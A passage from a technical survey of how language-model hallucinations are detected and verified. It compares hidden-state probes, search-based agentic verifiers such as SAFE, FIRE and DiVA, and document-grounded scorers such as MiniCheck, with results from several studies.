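The value of ρ in real training data is unknown, so for real questions Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between the Wikipedia articles that mention the entities in the question and those that mention the entities in the model's answer. In the 20% of cases with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than chance for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. The measure is rough, because entities also appear together when they are related. But this result and the surname experiment together make it unlikely that the weakness is limited to Cheang and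 colleagues' four questions about people.

### Clues in the benchmarks

Some probes do well because of how researchers built the test. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. In four of these, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so a detector may succeed by noticing differences in wording.

As a control, they measured word overlap between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer, without a language model. This reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular set of questions with answers generated by ChatGPT. The control is imperfect because it uses the reference answer, which a detector wouldn't have in practice. A more direct test with DRIFT, their own probe of how hidden states change between four upper layers, supports the same conclusion. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval in the usual format, but only 0.62 when the model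 had to write its own answers.

Most of the 22 methods were near chance without such clues, but SAPLMA and DRIFT did better. On HaluBench, where models write their answers freely, both reached about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 over twelve models. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, they scored 0.75 and 0.73 with the same Llama model. The word-overlap control scored 0.69 there, so wording may explain most of that result.

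Even the HaluBench result is less certain than it seems, because *PARALLAX* gives the control's score as about 0.50 in one place and 0.77 in another. The lead it reports for DRIFT fits the higher figure. If 0.77 is right, wording alone could explain much of the probes' success on HaluBench too.

The probes also transferred badly. DRIFT trained on HaluBench scored only 0.52 on RAGTruth, a set of texts that models wrote from supplied documents. Trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluBench, it scored 0.31, which is worse than chance and means it usually ranked correct answers below hallucinated ones.

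Spurious cues can also come from the answers themselves. In Li, Ma and Wang (2026), *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, two small models had to give the catalogue code of a hacking technique or software weakness from its description. A response counted as wrong if it contained a code that doesn't exist. For Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier given only the codes, without hidden states, reached an AUROC of 0.98. The same codes could appear in both training and test data, so the classifier could learn which ones were fake.

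To find out what hidden states add, Li and colleagues first built a baseline from everything else available, including the prompt, the text of the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They then added the hidden states and measured the gain in AUROC:

Δ_H = AUROC(S* + H) − AUROC(S*)

Adding the hidden states (H) to the baseline (S*) produced a gain of only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B on the code task, where the baseline was already close to perfect. The gains were larger on multiple-choice questions, at 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, though Llama's fell to 0.039 when the baseline also had the full response as input. Hidden states do carry extra information, but a probe's score on its own greatly exaggerates how much.

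### The case for probes

Other studies report much better results. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that a linear boundary separates truthful from hallucinated hidden states in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best layers were 13 to 18 of 32 for Llama and Mistral, which fits INTRA's choice of layers, and 19 to 25 of 28 for Qwen. However, the paper's four datasets include HaluEval and TruthfulQA, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that the label can largely be predicted from wording.

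*Grounding Probes* (2026) is harder to dismiss because it uses RAGTruth, the dataset on which SAPLMA and DRIFT did no better than chance. It trained linear probes on four open models that read text written by other models, as a verifier does. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. Asking the same models whether any part of the text lacked support, and using the probability of "Yes" as the score, gave only 0.418 to 0.728. The hidden states contained information that the models' verdicts didn't reflect.

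The small dataset may explain part of the conflict. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 RAGTruth responses, 400 of them for training, and DRIFT takes 49,164 numbers per response from Llama-3.3-70B as input. A probe with that many inputs and so few training examples can easily fit noise.

The success of *Grounding Probes* doesn't carry over directly to verification from memory, though, because RAGTruth tests faithfulness to a source document that the models were given. The probes' usefulness also depended on how common hallucinations were. Their F1 score at the standard threshold was 0.76 on the full test set, where about 35% of responses contained hallucinations, but it fell to about 0.40 on text from two models that hallucinated only about 10% of the time.

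Probes may also work well only on familiar phrasing. Haller and colleagues tested whether probes can still separate true statements from false ones when the wording changes but a reader could still tell which are true. They added typing errors, negated the statements, put them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. With Llama 3.1-8B, probes began at an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple true-or-false statements and got steadily worse as the wording became less like ordinary training text. The researchers retrained the probes on each altered version, so the decline comes from the model's hidden states and not just from probes that had learned the old wording. The performance of a method that uses the model's probability of "true" declined even faster.

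Results also vary between models. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, tested detectors on two models' answers to the same questions. On PopQA, SAPLMA scored 0.74 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.55 with Qwen2.5-14B. MIND, a probe that needs no human labels, scored 0.80 and 0.56 respectively. A developer who changes the underlying model therefore has to retest the probe as well as retrain it.

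The same study's results are a good reason to keep probes anyway. Su and colleagues compared detectors that use a model's internal or output signals with verifiers that retrieve evidence from Wikipedia. When one signal-based detector misjudged an answer, another was right about 50% of the time on average. When the two detectors were of different types, one was right in 63% of the cases the other misjudged. Retrieval sometimes missed the relevant page, while the signal-based detectors raised false alarms when a model could phrase a correct answer in many ways. Combining the two types usually gave the best results.

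## Agentic generative verifiers: searching, then writing a verdict

An agentic generative verifier searches for evidence before it writes a verdict, so it can judge claims that its model's training didn't cover. The gain can be large for facts that changed after training. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 such facts, such as a company's chief executive or a footballer's club, and had six models check current and outdated claims about them. Search raised the models' accuracy by 27 to 42 points.

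Search also gives the verifier more ways to fail. The evidence has to exist, the search has to return it, and the model has to read and interpret it correctly. Even then, the verdict the model writes may not match its conclusion.

### The search loop

The verifier first splits a text into atomic claims. For each claim, it writes a search query, reads the results and decides whether there is enough evidence to judge the claim. If there isn't, it writes another query based on what it has read. Once it stops searching, it writes its reasons and a verdict.

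*MERMAID* (2026) describes a typical loop. At step t, the model writes a thought th_t and an action a_t. If the action is a search, the search tool returns an observation o_t, and the system adds all three to a running record:

H_t = H_{t−1} ⊕ (th_t, a_t, o_t)

The symbol ⊕ means the new entry goes at the end of the record. For the claim that the Ponte Vecchio is in the city where Vivaldi was born, the first entry might contain the model's thought that it needs Vivaldi's birthplace, a search for it, and a page that gives it as Venice. The record also explains the verdict.

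The model normally decides when to stop searching. *HALT* (2026), a method for agents that answer questions, uses a rule instead. It starts from a list of facts that the evidence must establish, labels each new sentence as a match, a partial match or no match for each fact, and ends the search once every fact has a match. If the evidence doesn't exist, the rule never ends the search, so a fixed limit is also needed.

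An answer often comes with an explanation, which a verifier could wrongly treat as evidence. The prompt in *FineVerify* (2026) lets the model use the explanation to write search queries but never to support a verdict. It also provides a "not found" label.

### From fixed searches to a model in control

Two earlier systems shaped this design, though neither gave the model full control. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had language models write short biographies and measured the share of atomic facts in each that Wikipedia supported. For a text y with a set of facts A_y and a knowledge source C, the score is

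f(y) = (1/|A_y|) Σ_{a ∈ A_y} 1[C supports a]

FActScore gives each fact a 1 if the source supports it and a 0 otherwise, then averages them, so a biography with 7 supported facts out of 10 scores 0.7. The automatic version retrieves a fixed number of passages for each fact, adds the question "True or False?" and takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. The model never writes a query or triggers further retrieval.

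Even this fixed retrieval brought ChatGPT's estimate much closer to that of human annotators, who found support for 42.5% of the facts written by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. ChatGPT's estimate was 82.1% when it judged from memory and 47.6% when it had retrieved passages.

Jerry Wei and others introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024, and it replaced Wikipedia with Google. The model writes the queries one after another, then labels each fact as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. It chooses what to search for but not when to stop, because SAFE runs the same number of searches for every fact. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), that number is five, and the results often repeat one another. SAFE labels single facts, so a developer who wants a verdict on the whole answer has to combine the labels. *Confirmation bias*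 (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to combine them.

*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) also lets the model decide when to stop searching. The model can give a verdict before searching at all, and after a set number of searches it must give one based on the evidence it has. FIRE did slightly better than SAFE and two other systems while cutting the average cost of model calls by a factor of 7.6 and of searches by a factor of 16.5.

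The models often repeated a query, even when prompted to look for something new. Xie and colleagues tried ending the search when consecutive queries or results were nearly identical. On 631 claims, this cut search costs from $0.44 to $0.29 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

### Following the evidence to the verdict

Accuracy alone doesn't show which step failed, so in their comparison of search methods, described earlier, Pavlíček and colleagues also saved the passages each search returned, the passages that reached the judge, the judge's reply and the final verdict. Their 293 claims came from FEVER, its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. A single model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, made the search decisions and judged the claims, reading at most eight passages per claim when judging.

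The small collection held little except the evidence human annotators had used: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and the annotators' own notes for each AVeriTeC claim. Almost any search succeeds there, so most of the remaining errors must come from later steps. The full collection was all of Wikipedia or, for AVeriTeC, 72,768 archived web documents. The drop from the small collection to the full one was 17 to 29 points: from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0, and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC.

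For claims that had annotated evidence, the saved records show how far it got before each error:

| What happened to the evidence | Errors, small collection | Errors, full collection |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but left out of the judge's passages | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| All of it reached the judge, who gave a wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
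| **Total** | **62** | **90** |

When evidence was easy to find, nearly all the errors occurred after the search. In the full collection, most occurred when evidence was absent or the search had missed it. The table shows where the gaps were but doesn't prove that they caused the errors, since other passages could have settled some of the claims. For AVeriTeC, the last column also records whether the cited pages arrived, but the judge may not have received the relevant part of a page.

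### Evidence that does not exist or is not found

For many claims, a search finds no decisive evidence. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, took 1,913 claims from chatbot answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. They searched for each claim and kept up to ten pages from government bodies, news organisations and other vetted sources. Only two claims had no pages, yet professional annotators labelled 29% "not enough information", usually because the pages were about the right subject but didn't settle the claim. Decisive evidence may still exist for some of these claims, since the search excluded PDFs and fact-checking sites. A verifier that relies on search likewise has no way to distinguish a lack of evidence from a failure to find it.

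Finding nothing is a reason to doubt a claim only to the extent that a search would have found something if the claim were true. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a claim is true after a search finds nothing:

P(true | nothing) / P(false | nothing) = [P(true) / P(false)] × [P(nothing | true) / P(nothing | false)]

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false before a search, and the search never finds support for a false claim. If the claim is that someone won a Nobel Prize, the search might find support 99% of the time when the claim is true. Finding nothing then lowers the probability that it is true to about 1%. If the claim is that a minor actor once gave money to charity, the search might find support only 20% of the time when the claim is true. Finding nothing then lowers the probability only to about 44%, so a verdict of "false" would be wrong almost half the time.

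Labels such as "not supported" hide this difference. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from the search-based chatbot Perplexity AI that annotators had given that label. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. For seven others, the annotators had relied on reading a whole page, often because it didn't mention something it would be expected to mention. If an actress's page doesn't mention a film, it probably wasn't one of her notable films, but she could still have made a charitable donation that the page leaves out. The annotators had mislabelled three more, including the claim that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*, which the newspaper's page mentioned but his own didn't.

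A separate label for missing evidence helps only if the verifier uses it. When the verifier searched Pavlíček and colleagues' small collections, it correctly abstained on 49 of the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information". When it searched the full Wikipedia, it abstained on 14. It labelled nearly all the others "supported" or "refuted". These errors account for almost the whole drop in accuracy on the two Wikipedia datasets, since the verifier did about as well as before on claims that had evidence.

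The results with the small collections suggest why. For 39 of the 65 claims, the collections contained nothing on the subject, and the verifier got one wrong. For the other 26, they contained evidence for a closely related claim, and the verifier got 15 wrong. Abstaining seems easy when a search returns nothing relevant but hard when it returns pages about the right subject, as a search of all of Wikipedia usually does. But some of the additional verdicts may be right, because the researchers didn't check whether the larger collection contained evidence the annotators had missed.

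On AVeriTeC, the more common problem was that the search failed to find evidence. The archive held every cited page for only 39 of the 99 claims that cited one, and a single search returned all of those pages for six of the 39. Searching a large collection probably accounts for only part of the fall from 65% to 36%, because the small collections held annotators' notes, some of which stated the fact-checker's conclusion, while the archive held ordinary web pages.

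### Evidence found but not read

A search engine returns links with a short extract, or snippet, from each page. The model has to open a page to read the rest, and often it doesn't. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, using its built-in search, opened no page in 54% of the searches that Walters and colleagues recorded.

In August 2026, Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on March 1. The article was genuine and the source reliable, but the information was five months out of date.

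Across all the models, using the same search results, answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened. For sports facts, the open models' rates were 20.2% and 2.1%, respectively. These comparisons don't prove that reading a page prevents outdated answers, because models may open pages more often for some facts than for others.

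A more direct test used 50 sports claims. Google's Gemma 4 31B accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the right page in the search results. It opened no pages in those 14 cases. When the researchers put the page in its prompt, it never accepted the outdated claim. The smaller Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 errors in 49 to 8.

Results depend on the search tools as well as the model. Luna answered from snippets alone in only 10% of searches when it used the researchers' search tools instead of its own. Most prompts also required a fixed answer line with the option "cannot verify". In a separate check, requiring that line reduced Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 points, so Luna may do worse in ordinary conversation, where no such line is required.

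Some verifiers never open pages. SAFE reads only Google's snippets, and *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* describes how this led it to mark a true claim as unsupported. The claim was that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support it, but no snippet clearly did. Repetitive snippets also misled SAFE into accepting the claim that the film *City of God* received 50 Academy Award nominations (it received four). The paper's own verifier, which ran one query and processed the top five results more carefully, rejected that claim.

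### Evidence about a slightly different question

A page can be accurate and up to date and still not answer the question. Suppose someone asks who has won the Grammy for Album of the Year most often. A page that names Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins answers a narrower question, because sound engineers win the award too.

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied how often such pages mislead a model. When a search-equipped model answered a question wrongly, they asked it again with only the correct evidence. If it succeeded, they put the other search results back. If it then failed again, the other pages must have misled it, since it could use the evidence on its own. This was the main cause of failure for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best models in the study, ahead of failures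 to find the evidence.

Choosing the newest page works on older benchmarks, where nearly all the misleading pages predate the correct one, but it can fail when a page about a narrower question is newer than the page with the answer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Lazy Grounding* that search agents sometimes answer a question with the true answer to a closely related one.

Dates can create the same mismatch between a claim and its evidence, so Niwa and colleagues give the verifier a reference date with every claim. The answers to 46% of their questions can change over time. Of the wrong reference answers that Hu and colleagues found in existing datasets, 76% had become wrong because the facts changed, so an apparent error by a verifier may be an error in the benchmark.

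### Evidence read but misjudged

A verifier may have all the evidence and still fail to reach a verdict. In Pavlíček and colleagues' small collections, the verifier answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the datasets label supported or refuted. In 33 of those cases, the judge had received the complete annotated evidence, so a failed search does not explain the abstention.

In 18 of the 33 cases, the judge gave a verdict and the software overturned it. In the other 15, the judge itself abstained. One of these concerned the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film, where the evidence called it science fiction. The annotators took this as a refutation, but the judge reasonably didn't, since a film such as *Alien* is both. In four other cases, the evidence traced a story to a satirical or fabricated news site, but the judge required evidence about the event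 itself. A few cases needed a small calculation, such as dividing one count by another to check a percentage.

Most of these abstentions seem to reflect a stricter standard of proof than the annotators used. A developer could change that standard by stating in the prompt which inferences the judge may make. But the grouping of cases is tentative because Claude proposed it and no human checked it independently.

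To see whether other models also abstain too readily, the researchers gave ten judges identical passages. Of 215 claims labelled supported or refuted, each judge ended up with "not enough information" on between 17 and 82. The 9-billion-parameter model from the main experiment abstained least, on 17. Larger versions from the same family, with 27 and 122 billion parameters, abstained on 37 and 28, so increasing the model's size didn't fix the problem. At least seven judges abstained on the same 26 claims. No one checked whether the passages in this part of the study contained the complete evidence, so some abstentions may have been right.

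Niwa and colleagues found that all six of their models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on side details. The models also scored lower when they had to find the relevant content in longer sources or among several sources.

A model can also read the right page and still answer from memory. Walters and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a footballer's current Wikipedia page along with a list of facts that named his old club. In cases where the model answered with the old club, they found that the new club was ahead in some of the upper layers before the old one overtook it in the last few, so the page had influenced the model but not enough to change its answer.

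Long searches are also difficult because the question comes before everything the model retrieves. In one type of task, models had to find the single outdated line in a list of facts. Repeating the whole prompt after each page they opened corrected 41 of 157 failures.

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) examined 1,243 failed searches, averaging 73 messages each, by agents answering hard questions. Annotators marked the earliest step where each search went irreversibly wrong, and 46% of these steps fell in the last third of the search. The most common cause, at 27%, was mishandling the possible answers the agent was considering. The sample includes only failures that annotators could explain from the record, so it may underrepresent searches that never came near the answer.

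### A right judgement lost in the output

One FEVER claim states that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge marked the sentence as refuting the claim and reached the same conclusion in its reasoning, but wrote "supported" in the verdict field.

Pavlíček and colleagues' software checks each reply before accepting it. One of its rules allows a verdict of "supported" only if the judge has marked at least one passage as supporting. The judge had marked none here, so the software changed the verdict to "not enough information". The final answer was wrong even though the search had worked and the reasoning was right. A written verdict has only a few possible values, so a slip like this reverses the judgement instead of shifting it slightly.

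The rules produced 18 of the 33 wrongful abstentions. In ten of these, the judge's verdict had been correct. In five more, including the Labor Day case, the verdict field was wrong but the reasoning was right. Taking the verdict from the judge's marks on the passages would have fixed all five.

The same contradiction appeared in eight of the ten judges, including the one with 122 billion parameters. In 27 cases the verdict disagreed with all of the judge's confident passage marks, and in 19 of those the marks pointed to the correct label. The naive verifier that ranked the Roman gods did the reverse, reaching a correct verdict after wrong reasoning. The verdict is not always more reliable than the marks or reasoning before it, or less, so software that finds a conflict could query the judge again instead of abstaining.

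The most harmful rule applied to claims about what someone had said. If a claim contained a word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checked whether the evidence showed who had said it and when. This check blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were right. One claim, that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states", triggered the check because the software mistook "states" for a verb of speaking.

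On AVeriTeC, the rules reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. Answering "refuted" every time would have got 66 right. The rules did little harm on the Wikipedia claims, and they exist because a reader can't check a verdict that no passage supports. A developer who looked only at the final verdicts would have blamed the judge for all of these abstentions.

### More searches or better evidence

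If a single search misses evidence, the obvious remedy is to search again. None of the three ways that Pavlíček and colleagues tried in the full collections made up for the loss of accuracy. A "gate" asked the model after each search whether the passages were sufficient and, if not, what was missing. A "ledger" had it write up to three questions and search for answers to each. An agent chose its own actions and could run up to six searches. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts and the average number of model calls per claim:

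| Method | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 62.0 | 57.0 | 36.0 | about 1 |
| Single search, run again | 66.0 | 51.6 | 38.0 | about 1 |
| Gate | 65.0 | 55.9 | 34.0 | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Ledger | 63.0 | 57.0 | 37.0 | about 4.6 |
| Agent | 66.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 | 7.7 to 10.9 |

These differences mean little, because repeating the single search with the same settings (second row) changed its accuracy by as much as using the agent did on the two Wikipedia datasets. The judge gave different verdicts on 32 claims across the two runs, even though its input was identical for all but one claim.

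In a later run with less of this random variation, the gate gained one to four points, but the ledger and the agent still showed no clear gain. The agent gave the judge complete evidence less often than the single search did. On the Wikipedia claims, it sometimes found all the evidence but left some out of its final selection.

With about 100 claims per dataset, the study could not reliably detect a net change smaller than roughly eight to twelve verdicts. The researchers had also used all 293 claims while developing the system, so the results may not carry over to new ones. They therefore tested the agent and the single search on 714 new Wikipedia claims. The agent scored 54.2% and the single search 55.7%, which rules out a gain of more than about two points for the agent on such claims. They did not run a second test on AVeriTeC, where the agent had looked most promising.

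All these searches used one small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the extra evidence. In Hu and colleagues' tests, access to search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on fast-changing questions from 48.6% to 70.1%, but Gemma 4 31B's only from 15.3% to 17.4%.

The other remedy is better evidence. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan et al., 2025) tested 15 models on claims that the US organisation PolitiFact had already checked. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", or abstain. GPT-4o Search, which can search the web, agreed with PolitiFact on 77% of 6,137 claims. When it was also given the six most relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact articles, it agreed on 92%. For GPT-4o without search, adding the summaries raised agreement from 27% to 86%.

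The summaries made the task much easier, because each included PolitiFact's verdict and the right summary was among the six for 98% of claims. A model could score well by finding that summary and copying its rating. Hu and colleagues' models had to work out the answer from pages that disagreed. This difference probably explains why DeVerna and colleagues concluded that models mainly lack the right information, while Hu and colleagues found that they often misuse it.

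Curated context has two further limits. When the database search missed the right summary, the models often gave a rating anyway instead of abstaining. A collection of fact-checks also covers only claims someone has already checked, so it leaves out most new claims and most of what a chatbot writes about obscure subjects.

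## Agentic discriminative verifiers: searching, then scoring

An agentic discriminative verifier adds a search agent to an older kind of model, a small one that reads a document and a claim and scores how well the document supports the claim.

### Scoring a claim against a supplied document

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced three such models, the largest with only 770 million parameters. Given a document D and a claim c, the model returns a score M(D, c), and a score above 0.5 counts as "supported". If there are several documents, the claim gets the highest of its scores:

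score(c) = max_j M(D_j, c)

One supporting page is therefore enough for a claim to be accepted, even if many others contradict it, so a single unreliable page can lead the verifier to accept a false claim. The evidence also has to be in one document. In the Vivaldi question, one page gives the composer's birthplace and another describes the Rialto Bridge, but neither alone supports the claim that the bridge is in the city where he was born. A developer can join the pages into one text, though the datasets in *MiniCheck* didn't require models to combine widely scattered evidence.

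The researchers built much of the training data to prevent the model from relying on shared vocabulary. They split a claim into atomic facts, and for each fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when combined. If the fact is that a senator was under 40 when elected, one sentence could give the year of birth and the other the year of the election. GPT-4 then wrote one document that included both sentences and a similar document that omitted one of them, so only the first supports the claim.

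On a benchmark of ten datasets, the largest model averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy and GPT-4 averaged 75.3%. Checking the benchmark's 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. A small model can perform this well because comparing two texts takes much less stored knowledge than judging a claim from memory.

HHEM-2.1-Open, a free model from the AI search software company Vectara, measures whether a claim is faithful to a given document, not whether it is true. Given the document "The capital of France is Berlin", it scores the claim that the capital is Paris at 0.0111. The score also isn't a reliable probability that the document supports the claim. Given "I am in California", the model scores "I am in United States" at only 0.6474, although the claim follows with near certainty.

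Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares this model with HHEM-2.3, the company's commercial version, on summaries from RAGTruth. In every group of documents, the free model flagged at most 37.7% of the hallucinated summaries and gave them a median score of at least 0.643, above the threshold for "supported". HHEM-2.3 flagged at least 75.8% and gave them a median score of at most 0.063. Vectara has an interest in this result, but it also published the free model and its weaknesses. The company attributes the gap mainly to long documents, which the free model's base wasn't designed for. Document length can't explain the whole gap, because on one set of meeting transcripts both models did better with longer documents.

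The probes in *Grounding Probes*, described earlier, also score a response against a source text. Each one averages the hidden states of the response's tokens at a middle layer of the observer, the model that reads both texts, into one vector h and computes

P(unsupported) = σ(wᵀh + b)

The probe learns the weights w and b from 15,090 labelled responses, few enough that it can easily memorise them. For the largest observer, whose hidden states have 5,120 numbers each, an unrestricted probe reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data but 0.801 on new responses. Reducing the hidden states to 512 combined features before training raised the AUROC on new responses to 0.894.

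MiniCheck's largest model scored only 0.663 on the same responses. The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on other RAGTruth responses with the same kind of labels. MiniCheck wasn't, and it was designed to check single sentences, not whole responses. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.643 and 0.704 on summaries from HaluEval, a dataset they hadn't trained on.

### How DiVA searches and scores

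All of these models must be given a document. In DiVA, a language model searches for the evidence instead. It receives the question and the candidate answers. On each turn, it writes down what information it needs and sends one query, either to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which returns three passages, or to Google, which returns ten snippets. It adds the results to its log and searches again until it decides that it has enough. It can't open web pages, so it can miss evidence that the snippets leave out.

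The model then condenses the log into a list of useful facts and some step-by-step reasoning for each answer. The log for the Vivaldi question contains four searches, which the model reduces to three facts: Vivaldi composed the opera, he was born in Venice, and the Rialto is the city's most famous bridge. This puts evidence from several pages into one short text, which avoids MiniCheck's single-document limit.

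Finally, a scoring model reads the question, one answer and the notes on that answer, and returns a number. It is the same kind of language model as the one that searches, with a scoring layer added. Huang and colleagues print the scores for two questions:

| Question | Ranked first by people | Ranked second | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman god of the underworld | Dis Pater: 0.5409 | Pluto: 0.4580 | Hades: 0.2188 |
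| Bridge in Vivaldi's birthplace | Ponte di Rialto: 0.4448 | "Venice": 0.3479 | Ponte Vecchio: 0.2119 |

DiVA's order matches the human order both times.

### Training on pairs of answers

Only the scoring model needs training. Huang and colleagues took questions from the training sets of Natural Questions and HotpotQA and had language models write several answers to each. An LLM judge labelled the answers by comparing them with a reference. The researchers then randomly drew pairs, each with a better and a worse answer, had the judge confirm which was better, and ran the search and note-writing for both answers.

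DiVA trains on pairs of answers because it is easier to say which of two answers is more factual than to define what a factuality score of, say, 0.7 should mean. The training loss is the margin ranking loss described earlier, except that the scorer also reads the notes. With DiVA's margin of 0.1, the loss is 0.1 minus the gap between the two scores, or zero if the gap is larger than 0.1.

The printed scores can show how the loss works, although it was never applied to them because they come from test questions. Dis Pater scored 0.5409 and Pluto 0.4580, a gap of 0.0829. That is less than the margin of 0.1, so the loss would be 0.1 − 0.0829, or about 0.017, and training would push the two scores further apart even though their order is already right. Pluto and Hades are 0.2392 apart, so their loss would be zero and training would not push them further apart.

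DiVA's scores are supposed to reflect how serious an error is, but the loss requires the same minimum gap of 0.1 whether the worse answer is slightly off or absurd. More serious errors can still get larger gaps indirectly. If a correct answer scores at least 0.1 above a partly correct one, and the partly correct one scores at least 0.1 above a wrong one, the correct answer must score at least 0.2 above the wrong one.

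A response can also count as "more factual" than another without answering the question. One question in FGVeriBench asks for the nationality of Alice Delamar's father, who was American. The response ranked second is "I don't have information on Alice Delamar", and the one ranked last states that he was French. Ranking a refusal above a false answer is sensible, but it means a middling score may belong to a response that makes no claim about the father.

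To save storage, Huang and colleagues trained the scorer with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each of the model's original weight matrices W and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices whose shared dimension, the rank r, was 8 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and α is a fixed scaling number, here 32. A matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million weights, while a rank-8 correction to it has 64,000. One copy of the language model can therefore serve both parts of DiVA, with the correction switched on only for scoring. (The published settings give a rank of 0 for the 4-billion-parameter model. That would leave nothing to learn in the correction, so it is presumably a misprint.)

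### What each part contributes

Huang and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn and measured Kendall's tau, multiplied by 100, on FGVeriBench. The last row is the mean of the two averages they report, for single-fact and multi-step questions:

| What the scorer reads besides the question and answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (naive discriminative verifier) | 51.87 | 46.92 |
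| Notes from Wikipedia searches | 74.32 | 70.77 |
| Notes from web searches | 79.46 | 77.05 |
| Notes from both | 80.08 | 78.69 |
| The full search log from both | 68.52 | 76.28 |

Searching accounts for most of the improvement, and the choice of source matters much less. Adding Wikipedia to web search gained under two points. The old copy of Wikipedia probably does better here than it would in ordinary use, since the questions come from datasets published between 2017 and 2022, several of them built on Wikipedia. It would be useless for a claim about last month's news. Web search may also have an advantage here, because it could find the published questions and answers.

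Not all of the 7B model's 28-point gain comes from evidence, however. DiVA's scorer receives both search results and written reasoning, while the naive verifier receives neither. A fairer control would train a scorer on notes the model writes from memory. Huang and colleagues don't report one, so it's unknown how much of the gain comes from written reasoning.

Condensing the log improved the 7B model by 11.6 points but the 4B model by only 2.4. The 7B model gained much more on multi-step questions (16.6 points) than on single-fact ones (6.6). The researchers conclude that a scorer learns better from short, relevant input. Truncation may also contribute, because they trained the scorers on inputs of at most 1,024 tokens, and a log with several searches of ten snippets each can easily exceed that. If the same limit applied to the full logs, some of the evidence never reached the scorer.

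DiVA's results stayed fairly stable when the researchers varied the size of the scorer and kept a 7B model for the search, whereas the naive discriminative verifier improved with size. A naive verifier needs a large model because it relies on facts stored in its weights, but DiVA's scorer can get them from the notes. Smaller search models, however, failed to search effectively and produced notes that the scorer couldn't use. A sensible next design, which Huang and colleagues leave to later work, would pair a large search model with a small scorer.

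### What reaches the scorer

The scorer gets only what the notes kept from the agent's searches, and it can't request another search or look at the pages itself. To test how much this matters, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 count how many of the three candidate answers the retrieved text was relevant to. Verification accuracy rose steadily as this number went from zero to three, and fell sharply when the text was irrelevant. Obscure subjects probably explain part of this pattern, since they are harder both to search for and to judge.

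Notes can also contain claims the search didn't find. In the notes on Pluto, the model wrote that Dis Pater is often the formal Roman title. This is the only fact that favours Dis Pater over Pluto, and it doesn't appear in the printed search results. The paper shortens those results, so a full passage may have contained it. But the model may also have added it from its own knowledge of Roman religion, and the scorer can't distinguish retrieved facts from remembered ones. Where the model's knowledge is limited, it could add an invented detail in the same way.

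The prompt for writing the notes calls for useful facts, reasoning and then a final verdict of "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Intermediate" on the answer. Each benchmark question has one answer of each kind. If the scorer uses these verdicts and they are right, it could rank the answers by converting the verdicts into numbers, without using any evidence.

The paper lists only facts and reasoning in the condensed notes, and the printed examples have no verdict line, so the scorer probably doesn't receive one. But the reasoning can still include the model's opinion. The reasoning about Hades ends with the model calling the answer incorrect for this question, and the scorer gave the answer 0.2188. That sentence may have lowered the score more than the evidence did.

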